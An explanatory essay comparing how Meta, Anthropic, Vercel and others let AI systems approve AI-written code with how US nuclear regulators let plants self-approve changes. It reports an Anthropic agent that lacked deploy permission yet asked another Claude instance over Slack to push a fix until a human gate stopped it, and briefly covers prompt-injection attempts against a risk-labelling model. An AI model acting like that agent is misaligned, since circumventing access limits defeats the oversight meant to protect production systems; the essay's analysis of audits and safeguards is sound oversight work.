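# Loosening automated approval of AI-written code: what aviation and nuclear practice predicts

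## What is being loosened, and why look to aviation and nuclear power?

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed edit to a program before it joins the shared code. Until recently, the reviewer was nearly always a person. Some software companies now let automated systems approve some of their AI-written code without human review, and they are increasing the share approved this way. The best-documented case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, whose RADAR system estimates the risk of each edit and can approve the safer ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company relaxed its limit so that the safest half of edits could qualify, up from the safest quarter.

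Aviation and nuclear regulators faced a similar decision long ago. Aircraft manufacturers and reactor operators make far more changes than regulators could review individually, so regulators let them approve many changes themselves and require regulatory approval for the rest. Over the decades, regulators have gradually let companies approve more changes themselves, and have sometimes taken back some of that authority after trouble. Software companies have very little experience with adjusting approval authority this way.

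### One change, from keyboard to release

In an invented example, the photo-upload page of a large website crashes whenever a file has no name, and a programmer sets out to fix it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the first steps in such a fix. The programmer, or an AI agent following the programmer's instructions, works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't harm anyone else. Related edits go into a commit, a labelled, reversible entry in the project's history. When the fix seems complete, the programmer submits it for a reviewer to judge as a unit. Developers on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, call this submission a pull request, and Meta's engineers call it a diff.

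Automated tests run the altered code on known inputs, perhaps including a file without a name, and compare the results with the correct answers. A reviewer also reads the change. Newman, Bird and colleagues explain in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) that either the change's author or a software tool picks the reviewer, who comments on particular lines. The author revises the change, and the two repeat this until the reviewer accepts or rejects it. An accepted change can then merge, meaning it becomes part of the shared code, which Meta calls landing.

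Once a fix is merged, Meta releases it to users in stages, starting with a small trial called a canary release. Engineers watch the logs for signs of trouble and roll the change back if errors climb. A production incident is a failure in the live service serious enough for the company to record and investigate. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that tens of thousands of changes go through this process each day.

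Catching faults is only part of the reviewer's job. Newman and colleagues also list better code, the spread of knowledge, a team's awareness of what its members are doing, and shared ownership of the code. Adams and colleagues add that developers keep to higher standards when they know a peer will look at their work. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues hesitated to hand review to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A model that predicts incidents doesn't measure these benefits, so a company could take human readers off its safest changes, see no rise in incidents, and still lose track of how its own code works.

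### Scores, thresholds and tiers

A company that lets some changes skip human review needs to estimate each change's risk before it merges. Meta does this with its Diff Risk Score. Its engineers trained a model on past changes, including those that had caused serious failures. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, a large language model receives the change and answers 1 if the change could cause an outage or 0 if not. The relative strength of the two answers gives a risk score between 0 and 1. Meta first used the score to let the lowest-risk changes merge during periods such as the holiday season, when it had previously forbidden all merging.

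RADAR uses the score as a percentile, which is a change's rank among all changes. The approval threshold is the highest percentile at which a change may merge without a human reviewer. Here are ten invented changes, from safest to riskiest, under two thresholds.

| Rank | Change | Threshold at 20th percentile | Threshold at 50th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct a spelling mistake in a comment | no human needed | no human needed |
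| 2 | Delete a function that nothing uses | no human needed | no human needed |
| 3 | Add a message to a log | human reviews | no human needed |
| 4 | Rename a variable in three files | human reviews | no human needed |
| 5 | Handle a file that has no name | human reviews | no human needed |
| 6 | Update an outside library | human reviews | human reviews |
| 7 | Change how often a failed request repeats | human reviews | human reviews |
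| 8 | Rewrite a database query | human reviews | human reviews |
| 9 | Alter the login rules | human reviews | human reviews |
| 10 | Restructure a shared database | human reviews | human reviews |

Raising the threshold increases the number of changes that can go ahead without a human from two to five. Changes 3, 4 and 5, the newly admitted band, qualify only because the company raised the threshold. If the ranking is any good, they are riskier than changes 1 and 2, so a clean record for the first two is weak evidence about the new band. A low score may not be enough on its own. At Meta, most low-scoring changes must also satisfy an automated reviewer, an AI system that reads the code and either accepts it or sends it to a human.

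A company can sort changes into tiers, each with its own approval rules, instead of applying one threshold to everything. If the log message in change 3 is part of the payments code, and the company wants a human to read everything in that tier, change 3 waits for a reviewer however low it scores. Meta bases its tiers partly on authorship. By default, a human-written change must be in the safest 5% to qualify for automated approval, and a change from most AI sources must be in the safest 20%. The 50% limit is for automated sources with a good record.

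Meta's engineers introduced the score in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) and tested it by counting how many past failures it would have held back. Holding back the riskiest half of changes caught 84.6% of the serious failures, and a language-model version raised that to about 89%. Liu and colleagues put outages at roughly two per thousand changes. If these figures hold for the same body of code, about twenty of every 10,000 changes will cause an outage, and two or three of those will be in the half rated safer. That is about one change in 2,000, compared with one in 300 in the riskier half. The score does separate riskier changes from safer ones, but holding back only the riskier half still leaves a few bad changes for the other checks to catch.

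The model's estimates may also be too low for changes that nobody reads. The past failures it learned from happened at a company where a person typically reviewed each change before release, so it has learned mostly which changes fail even after review.

Percentiles also don't measure the absolute level of risk. If every change became twice as dangerous and the company ranked them again, a cutoff at the 50th percentile would still select half of them. The same percentile can also represent different levels of risk at different companies. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study of Amazon's Prime Video service, reports that about 5% of production commits lead to a formally reviewed incident, some 25 times Meta's outage rate. Much of that gap may come from how each company defines an incident, but a company that adopted Meta's 50th percentile still wouldn't know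 how much risk it was accepting.

### The queue behind the loosening

The pressure to raise thresholds comes from the volume of code waiting for review. According to Adams and colleagues, significant lines per change landed by a human at Meta rose 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer rose 51%. They attribute over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly three times as many lines per developer as a year earlier, though the figures may not cover exactly the same changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

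Meta built RADAR to relieve this queue, so its engineers have a reason to stress the problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) also reports a shortage of review capacity, citing a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, an organisation for engineering managers. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools and stands to gain from that answer, sponsored the survey. Meta looks unusual beside the respondents, 82% of whom said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges.

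Newman and colleagues surveyed a larger sample, 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. No review vendor backed the study, although three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Among developers who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because the busiest people adopted it first.

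The same survey may provide the best argument for loosening. When asked how often they reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% of respondents said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). An automated reviewer should be compared with the review a human would actually give, which may be only a glance for a minor change at the end of a long day.

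Demirer and colleagues studied what reaches users, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that adopting interactive coding agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the work humans still do, including review. But they cannot separate review from other late steps in their data, such as deciding what is worth releasing, and most of the data comes from public projects. The study is decent evidence of a bottleneck somewhere after code is written, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck is review.

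A company wants a higher threshold because the queue is long. Whether that threshold is safe enough is a separate question, and the nuclear industry has a formal way of arguing such questions.

### Safety cases and approval by exception

That formal argument is the safety case. *Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published for its inspectors in June 2026, defines one as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case links claims to evidence through reasoning, and it can cover a whole site or a single modification. The operator owns the safety case, carries the legal responsibility for it and is its main user. ONR expects the operator to state uncertainties and weak points openly, and tells inspectors to be wary of a "good news culture". Another warning sign it lists is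 a case that gives too little thought to the cumulative effect of many modifications, which should concern anyone who merges thousands of small code changes a day.

A safety case for raising the threshold for automated code approval would begin with a claim, for instance that the additional changes approved will cause no more than a stated number of incidents a year. It would then give the reasons for believing the claim, the data supporting those reasons, and the questions the data cannot settle.

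The phrase "safety case by exception" is sometimes used for what software companies might borrow from aviation and nuclear power. It is shorthand for real arrangements in which routine changes proceed under standing rules and only exceptions go to the regulator, though it is not an established term in either industry. "Approval by exception" describes these arrangements better, because only the regulator's approval is reserved for exceptions. Operators must manage routine changes safely too, but the effort varies. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, operators give more detail where the risks are greater, and inspectors choose and sample what they examine in proportion to risk.

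Even the shorter term, "safety case", needs care. A 2019 official notice on British military aviation, *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, criticised its inconsistent use and the various prefixes people had added to it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* ties the term to a division of labour in which the operator, who understands the system, must identify and manage the risks rather than simply follow a rulebook.

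ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which ONR has since replaced, acknowledged that many countries divide the work differently. TÜV NORD's *The problems with innovation in the nuclear industry* gives the United States as the prime example of a prescriptive regime, where the regulator specifies how an operator must demonstrate safety. British regulators set goals and leave the demonstration to the operator. An American reactor operator can therefore work under approval by exception without writing a safety case in the British sense. The sorting of changes is common to both countries and to civil aviation.

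The comparison with code therefore depends on which features made those arrangements work and whether code approval has them. Some look easy enough to copy. A software company can write its rules down before it needs them, audit a sample of the changes it let through, and lower the threshold again after a bad month. It can also undo most changes quickly, which a reactor operator seldom can. Outside review is much harder to copy. A nuclear operator takes its exceptions to a regulator that neither built the plant nor sells its electricity, whereas a change that RADAR doesn't approve goes to another Meta employee.

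## How do companies let software approve AI-written code today?

Meta's RADAR, whose design the company described in May 2026, is a chain of checks. A change that passes every check merges without a human reviewer; otherwise, it goes to a person. Adams and colleagues describe the checks in enough detail to identify several that a company could loosen, including the risk threshold.

### How a change passes through RADAR

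Suppose an AI tool at Meta proposes deleting an unused function. RADAR first separates automated changes from human-written ones, then identifies the tool that produced the change.

Some automated changes come from codemods, programs that make the same edit across a whole codebase, such as moving every file to a new version of an interface. If a codemod follows only fixed rules, Meta can vet it once and then accept its changes without an AI review of each one. Other codemods use a language model, whose output can vary from file to file, so RADAR checks each change they make.

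RACER is an AI agent that works from runbooks. A runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as removing dead code or fixing broken tests. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes landed without human revisions.

RADAR also excludes some automated changes from automatic approval, however low their risk score. It sends a change to a human if it touches open-source code or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on the accuracy of company accounts. It does the same if another rule already requires an extra review, or if the change comes from a source that Meta hasn't admitted to the scheme.

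If the deletion gets past these exclusions, RADAR compares its risk score with the threshold for its source. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, but these are the usual ones:

| Source of the change | Approval threshold | AI review of each change? | What Meta checks about the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codemod with fixed rules | none | no | the codemod itself, once |
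| Codemod that uses a language model | 20th percentile | yes | the codemod's configuration |
| RACER runbook | 20th percentile | yes | its record over 60 days |
| RACER runbook on Meta's list of trusted runbooks | 50th percentile | yes | its record over 60 days, which must be strong |
| Human author | 5th percentile | yes | the author's role, experience and on-call duties |

Engineers face the tightest limit. Adams and colleagues' only explanation is that human and automated changes differ in risk and volume. A likely reason is that a runbook does one narrow job many times, so Meta can learn how it behaves, while an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last.

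A change with a low enough score goes to the automated reviewer, a language model that sorts each part of the change into categories Meta has predefined as safe or risky. Deleting dead code, adding log messages, reformatting and adding tests count as safe. Risk signals include likely bugs, security holes, slower performance, major restructuring and code that would take a lot of effort to review, and any one of them sends the change to a human. The reviewer can accept a change only if it puts every part in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

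These rules are less restrictive than they sound. The reviewer can also accept changes to what a program does if it judges them correct and low-risk. The 8 out of 10 is the model's own rating, and Adams and colleagues report no test of how often the model is right when it gives that rating.

The last check is deterministic validation, which Adams and colleagues barely describe. The term normally covers tests and other automatic checks whose results don't depend on a model's judgement. RADAR then waits for a set time before merging an automated change, and a human can reject it during the delay. The change merges unless somebody stops it, whereas ordinary review requires somebody to approve it first. How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone looks at the change during the delay, and Adams and colleagues report neither how long the delay is nor how often people use it to stop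 a change.

Human-written changes go through similar checks in two steps. The author must hold an eligible job or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rota, the group of engineers who respond when the software fails. Interns on the software engineering staff must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't spell out, to decide whether to cancel that review. Authors can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

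### How a source earns a looser limit, and loses it

A runbook's changes can skip human review only if the runbook has a clean record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents and merged enough changes for the record to be meaningful. Human reviewers must have rejected few of its changes, and engineers must have reverted, or undone, few of those that were merged. Adams and colleagues don't give numbers for "few" or "enough".

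The 60-day test depends on a runbook's record rather than the change it proposes, so RADAR could block an edit from a runbook with a history of reverts and let an identical edit from another runbook proceed. A runbook fails the test after a single incident, so it should lose automated approval until that incident is more than 60 days old. Meta keeps a denylist, which permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that automation can't alter the testing machinery without human oversight. This precaution is sensible because a fault in the tests would weaken a check on every other change.

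Daily caps limit how much damage a faulty runbook can do before anyone notices. They range from 10 changes a day to 2,000 for runbooks with established safety records. The upper cap is generous, since all of RACER's runbooks together were landing only 3,000 changes a week.

Each organisation within Meta can choose its own risk thresholds, the automated sources it accepts, and whether human-written changes may merge before a colleague reads them. One organisation, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it in effect skips the risk score and relies on the automated reviewer. But they also list OrgA among the organisations that use the 20th and 50th percentiles, and they don't reconcile the two descriptions. If the first description is right, part of Meta has already gone well beyond the 50th percentile.

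Meta can pause automation for any use that causes incidents. But the record test, the denylist and the pause all act on individual sources. Adams and colleagues describe no rule for lowering the threshold itself, for example from the 50th percentile back to the 25th.

### What Meta reports

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached about 25,000 reviews a day. It was approving 60.31% of eligible changes under the looser threshold. Adams and colleagues don't give the rate under the old threshold.

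Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at a third of the rate and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Both figures cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't approve. Domain experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is unclear. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the low rates don't by themselves show that the looser threshold was safe.

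The typical change also spent 35% less time in review than a human-reviewed one. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

### Tiers, shadow mode and samples at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faces the same pressure. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. According to Clinton, Anthropic sorts its code into tiers by risk and decides how far to automate review in each, so the review a change gets depends first on the code it touches rather than on a risk score for the change. Some entire codebases require strict human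 approval.

Several AI agents review each pull request at Anthropic, each with a narrow task. A new AI reviewer begins in shadow mode, where it posts comments for a human to approve and has no authority of its own. The security team also plants malicious changes to see whether the reviewer catches them. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a human reviewer, because the team knows the right answer in advance, while the human and the AI may both miss the same problem. Clinton says shadow mode lasts until the reviewer has earned trust, but doesn't say how many planted changes it must catch or how often it must agree with the human.

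Once an automated reviewer has authority to approve code, Anthropic logs each approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier approvals. This should find more mistakes per hour of checking than a random sample would, if the risk estimates are sound. Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if nobody samples an agent's decisions, but doesn't publish the sample size or the error rate at which Anthropic would withdraw a reviewer's authority.

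Anthropic has already loosened one approval rule. Its security staff used to assess the design of each new project before launch. They built a Claude-based tool to do the assessment and, once they were confident in its risk judgements, let teams approve their own projects when Claude rated the launch low-risk. This is effectively approval by exception, with Claude's rating determining which projects are exceptions.

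Clinton also describes a failure at Anthropic involving an agent that investigated production faults and could propose fixes but had no permission to deploy them. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude instance on Slack and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that limits should rest on what an agent can access, not on its instructions or on assumptions about what it can do. An AI reviewer's good record in shadow mode likewise applies only to the model tested, because an upgrade can change its behaviour. Clinton says that all new AI reviewers go through shadow mode, but doesn't make clear whether an upgraded one counts as new.

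The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gone further. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that once the team's automated reviews were broad and deep enough, it began to seek the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A developer writing as paddo (2026) describes the process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude runs the tests, agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding before a person sees it. A separate security review can block the merge. A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people, if any, must approve it. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%.

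If the team followed its goal literally, it would keep cutting human review until reverts or incidents rose, and so would find the safe limit by crossing it. Reverts and incidents also don't measure everything review is for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind, now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it.

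### Labels in place of percentiles

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, uses a language model to label each pull request in its largest repository as high-risk or low-risk. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. Software approves the low-risk ones, and 58% of all pull requests there now merge without a human reviewer, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The model should label changes to login, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity as high-risk, and changes to styling, documentation, tests or features that are still switched off as low-risk. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that alters 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and some protected parts of the code always need a human reviewer.

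Vercel tuned the model to favor unnecessary reviews over missed dangers, but it still labels only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk. The rest, about one in thirteen, are labelled low-risk and can merge unread unless one of the two overriding rules stops them. The model must quote the lines that support its judgement before it gives a label, and it defaults to low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk. Quoting keeps the model focused on the code rather than the pull request's title. But some dangers aren't visible in the edited lines, such as when a harmless-looking edit breaks a distant part of the program, and the low-risk default makes them easier to miss.

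The company introduced the system in three phases. At first the model labelled pull requests without affecting them, while staff spent about three weeks refining its instructions. Then it posted its labels and reasons where engineers could dispute them. Only in the last phase did a low-risk label replace a human approval. Before starting, Vercel set conditions that would end the experiment:

- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%
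- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, again three times the usual rate
- negative sentiment in the team

Vercel's engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk ones that were still reviewed. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for the unreviewed ones could be as high as 0.6%, which is below the 1% safety limit it had set. Engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so for the trickier changes, which limits what the comparison between the two groups can show.

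The 5.1% trigger was also loose. The reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of 0.39%, so even if Vercel had applied the trigger to the unreviewed changes alone, their revert rate could have risen to thirteen times that level before the experiment ended. Vercel still deserves credit for stating its numbers before it had results to defend. It has since made the arrangement permanent and tracks reverts, rollbacks and the model's accuracy every week, but it gives no triggers for this phase.

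Rules based on risk labels can also loosen without anyone deciding that they should. A label sets which kinds of change qualify but, unlike a percentile, doesn't limit their share of the total. If Vercel's agents wrote twice as many styling changes, twice as many would merge unread under the same rules. A reworded instruction or a new model could also move a whole class of changes from high-risk to low-risk, which would be harder to notice than a move from the 25th percentile to the 50th.

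Anyone who can put text in a pull request may try to manipulate the model that reads it. Vercel strips invisible characters that could hide instructions, and never automatically approves pull requests from first-time contributors. Its model can only return a label, so a successful attack would get one pull request approved but couldn't make the model run code.

Other companies have published less. Clinton reports that Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Intercom's deployments doubled, while downtime from breaking code changes fell 35%. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, which makes marketing software, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

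These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because they measure shares of different things. Vercel's 58% is a share of all pull requests in one repository, Intercom's 19% is a share of the company's pull requests, and Meta's 60.31% is a share of only the changes that were eligible. A repository full of web pages and documentation should also have a larger share of harmless changes than one full of payment code, so a high percentage may reflect the kind of work more than the company's willingness to take risks.

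### From company practice to product

Until recently, a company that wanted automated approval had to build it. PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta and is widely used to build AI models, is making the method available to others. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced in a playbook for AI coding that it would write an open-source version of RADAR, called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November, GreenLight let an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. RADAR excludes open-source code, so GreenLight automates approvals that Meta's rules leave to humans.

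PyTorch's plan for GreenLight was cautious, however. PyTorch said it intended to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without relaxing its standard for accepting code. The plan restricted automated approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question. Under the playbook, authors who use AI instead of writing code by hand should also read every line, and in May PyTorch didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. If maintainers follow these rules, GreenLight removes the second human reader, but the author still reads the code. A RACER change that passes all of RADAR's checks, by contrast, may have had no human reader.

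Anthropic began selling a similar service on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a set of agents, still partly in beta, that review pull requests, repair them and decide which are ready to merge. The approving agent follows a policy that the customer writes in a file in its own repository. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, the policy can set how many people must approve each kind of change and can require human approval for sensitive code. It can also let the author count as the human approver. A customer who chose this option could require human approval and still merge sensitive code that only its author had read.

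Anthropic suggests that customers start in observe mode, in which the agent posts its decisions but approves nothing, and enforce the policy once those decisions match the human reviewers'. This is close to shadow mode, but with less testing. Anthropic's own security staff plant malicious changes to test a new automated reviewer, whereas a small customer may only compare the agent's decisions with those of busy human reviewers.

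At OpenAI, an AI security reviewer examines every engineer's pull request and can block the merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026). Mistakenly blocking a change delays an engineer but doesn't put a fault in front of users, as mistakenly approving one can. A company could also add a blocking reviewer without loosening approval at all, by keeping every human approval it already required. However, InfoQ lists OpenAI among the companies that describe ways to automate approval while keeping humans on risky changes, so the blocking reviewer may be only part of what OpenAI does.

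### Who sets the limit, who checks and what tightens it

Where it is clear who sets the limit, the organisation that wants its code merged faster sets it and also checks the results. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped to build the rules and track their performance, but this person also works for Vercel. Only Vercel has named figures at which it would have stopped. Meta's rule of no incidents in 60 days is just as definite, but it applies to one runbook at a time. In the table, "not given" means that the information is missing from the accounts cited above.

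| Scheme | Who sets the threshold | Who audits | What triggers tightening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's RADAR | organisations within Meta | Meta's own experts examine incidents; any sampling audit of approvals not given | for a runbook, an incident within 60 days or too many reverts or rejections; for the threshold itself, not given |
| Anthropic's internal review | Anthropic | Anthropic staff check a risk-weighted sample; size not given | not given |
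| Vercel | Vercel, with its head of governance, risk and compliance | Vercel tracks reverts, rollbacks and accuracy weekly | during the experiment, reverts above 5.1%, rollbacks above 7.2 a week or negative team sentiment; since then, not given |
| Intercom | not given | not given | not given |
| PyTorch's GreenLight | PyTorch; level not given | not given | not given |
| Claude Ship | each customer, in its policy file | each customer, in observe mode; later audits not given | left to the customer, who can rewrite the policy |
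| OpenAI's blocking reviewer | not given | not given | not given |

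## How do nuclear regulators decide which plant changes need their approval?

In the United States, a nuclear plant's operator decides whether a change needs the regulator's approval by applying a test written by the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The test is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The operator records its reasoning and, if the change fails the test, must get a licence amendment before going ahead. Inspectors later check a sample of these decisions. Meta and Vercel, by contrast, set their own rules for approving code changes.

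The test determines only who decides on a change, not whether the change is safe. Many changes that fail it are safe, and the NRC approves them.

### Screening and the eight criteria

A reactor's licence is based on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with a list of possible accidents. If engineers want to replace a cooling pump, they first check whether the replacement counts as a change under the rule, a step known as screening. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of the rule, counts it as a change if it affects a design function (a job the equipment has to do), the way the plant performs or controls that job, or an analysis showing that the job will get done. A new pump with a different flow rate would probably count, but repainting the existing pump wouldn't.

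The engineers also check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. If it would, the plant needs a licence amendment, however small the risk. Otherwise, they evaluate the change in writing against eight criteria, and it needs prior approval if it meets any of them. The examples below are invented.

| The change would... | Example |
| --- | --- |
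| make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | a new relief valve sticks open more often, letting coolant escape |
| make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | an emergency generator gets a less reliable starter |
| make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | a new air filter traps less radioactive iodine |
| make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse | a larger gas tank releases more radioactivity if its valve fails |
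| create the possibility of a new type of accident | a new hydrogen pipe runs past a safety building |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | two pumps with separate controls now share one software controller, so a single fault can stop both |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | the metal tubes around the fuel may run hotter than their limit |
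| depart from the method of analysis in the safety report | a new computer program gives less cautious fuel temperatures |

An improvement on one criterion doesn't offset a problem on another. The shared pump controller might be more reliable than the two it replaces, but the plant would still need NRC approval because one fault could now stop both pumps. However, industry guidance limits what counts as a "possibility" by letting plants disregard new failures that are much less likely than those they have already analysed.

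The other criteria depend on calculated results, so the criterion on methods restricts changes to how those results are calculated. Otherwise, a plant operator could make a risky change look harmless by switching to a more lenient calculation. The operator may change a method without asking the NRC only if the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. An equivalent rule for code would require a company to get outside agreement before adopting a risk model that scores changes more leniently.

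The NRC added the word "minimal" to its test in 1999. Before then, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (1999), plants could make changes without approval unless the changes altered the technical specifications or raised an "unreviewed safety question". Read strictly, that phrase covered any increase in the probability of an accident, however small. Plants applied the old criteria inconsistently, and the NRC replaced them with the present, looser test.

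### Records, reports and inspectors

For each change it approves itself under the rule, the plant must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need a licence amendment. It must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, which can be many decades later, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises the evaluation. The NRC may therefore first learn of a change nearly two years after the plant made it.

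Changes that the plant screened out aren't evaluated against the eight criteria, so they needn't appear in this report. If an engineer wrongly decides that a new pump doesn't affect a design function, the NRC can discover the mistake only by looking at the plant's own files. The NRC's guidance for its inspectors, *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), therefore covers both which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval. Under the NRC's routine inspection programme, inspectors have traditionally visited every three years to read a sample of the evaluations and a sample of the screened-out changes.

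An automated code reviewer can write a reason for every approval with almost no extra work, and Anthropic already logs these reasons. But software companies lack an outside inspector who chooses which files to examine, including those the company thought too minor to mention.

### San Onofre

San Onofre, a plant in southern California, is the best-known case of self-approval under 50.59 followed by serious trouble. Between 2009 and 2011 its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both working reactors. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes carrying hot, radioactive water from the reactor. Heat passes through the tube walls and boils a separate supply of clean water, and the steam drives the turbine. A hole in a tube lets radioactive water into the clean supply.

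Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the replacement generators with more tubes than the originals, a different alloy and redesigned supports. Edison asked the NRC to approve related changes to the technical specifications, but concluded under 50.59 that the new generators themselves didn't need prior approval.

On 31 January 2012, less than a year after one of the reactors restarted with its new generators, a tube leaked. Operators shut the reactor down, and the release of radioactivity was small. Inspections found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's computer model had badly underestimated how fast steam and water would flow among the tubes. The other reactor was already shut for refuelling, and neither ran again. Edison announced in June 2013 that it was closing the plant.

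An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Edison had provided the information the rules required about the new design, but it left open whether Edison had changed its methods of analysis in a way that needed approval. In 2013 the NRC cited Edison for failing to check the design adequately. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that NRC inspectors who examined Edison's 50.59 evaluation in 2009 had missed an opportunity to find its weaknesses.

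Inspectors had included the change that later closed San Onofre in their sample, but they didn't see what was wrong with it. It's also unclear whether a full NRC review would have saved the plant, because a reviewer would have had to question Mitsubishi's flow calculations specifically. The design and the case for installing it without approval both depended on those calculations, so one error undermined both. I take this as stronger evidence against trusting a single prediction than against self-approval in general.

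### How much added risk the NRC will accept

The text of 50.59 doesn't give a number for "minimal". For changes that plants submit to the NRC, the agency does give numbers, in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The numbers are based on probabilistic risk assessment, a way of estimating how often rare accidents will happen. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and trace the failures that could follow each one. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the backup cooling fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, that chain damages the core about once in a million years. Adding up the frequencies of all the chains gives the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that the reactor's core is damaged.

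The guide sets five principles for a proposed change:

- It meets current regulations, unless the plant is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The plant monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the principle about small increases comes with numerical limits:

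| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Condition on the plant's total | NRC's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| less than 1 in a million | no calculation of the total required, unless there are signs that it is well above 1 in 10,000 | considers the change |
| between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | the plant must reasonably show that its total is below 1 in 10,000 | considers the change |
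| more than 1 in 100,000 | none | would not normally consider the change |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action. A change has to satisfy both sets. The second set is one way the guide accounts for consequences, since core damage harms far fewer people if the radioactive material stays inside the containment building.

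The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk and still met its legal duty to protect the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because the risk estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. The estimates also leave out some influences on risk, such as how well the organisation running the plant performs.

When the NRC makes the decision, it deliberately treats the limits in the table as approximate, so a plant slightly over a limit can argue that its estimate was too pessimistic. But a plant using a process that lets it approve its own changes must go to the NRC if its estimate exceeds the limit. This is sensible, because the people who want a change are the most likely to find reasons why the estimate is too high.

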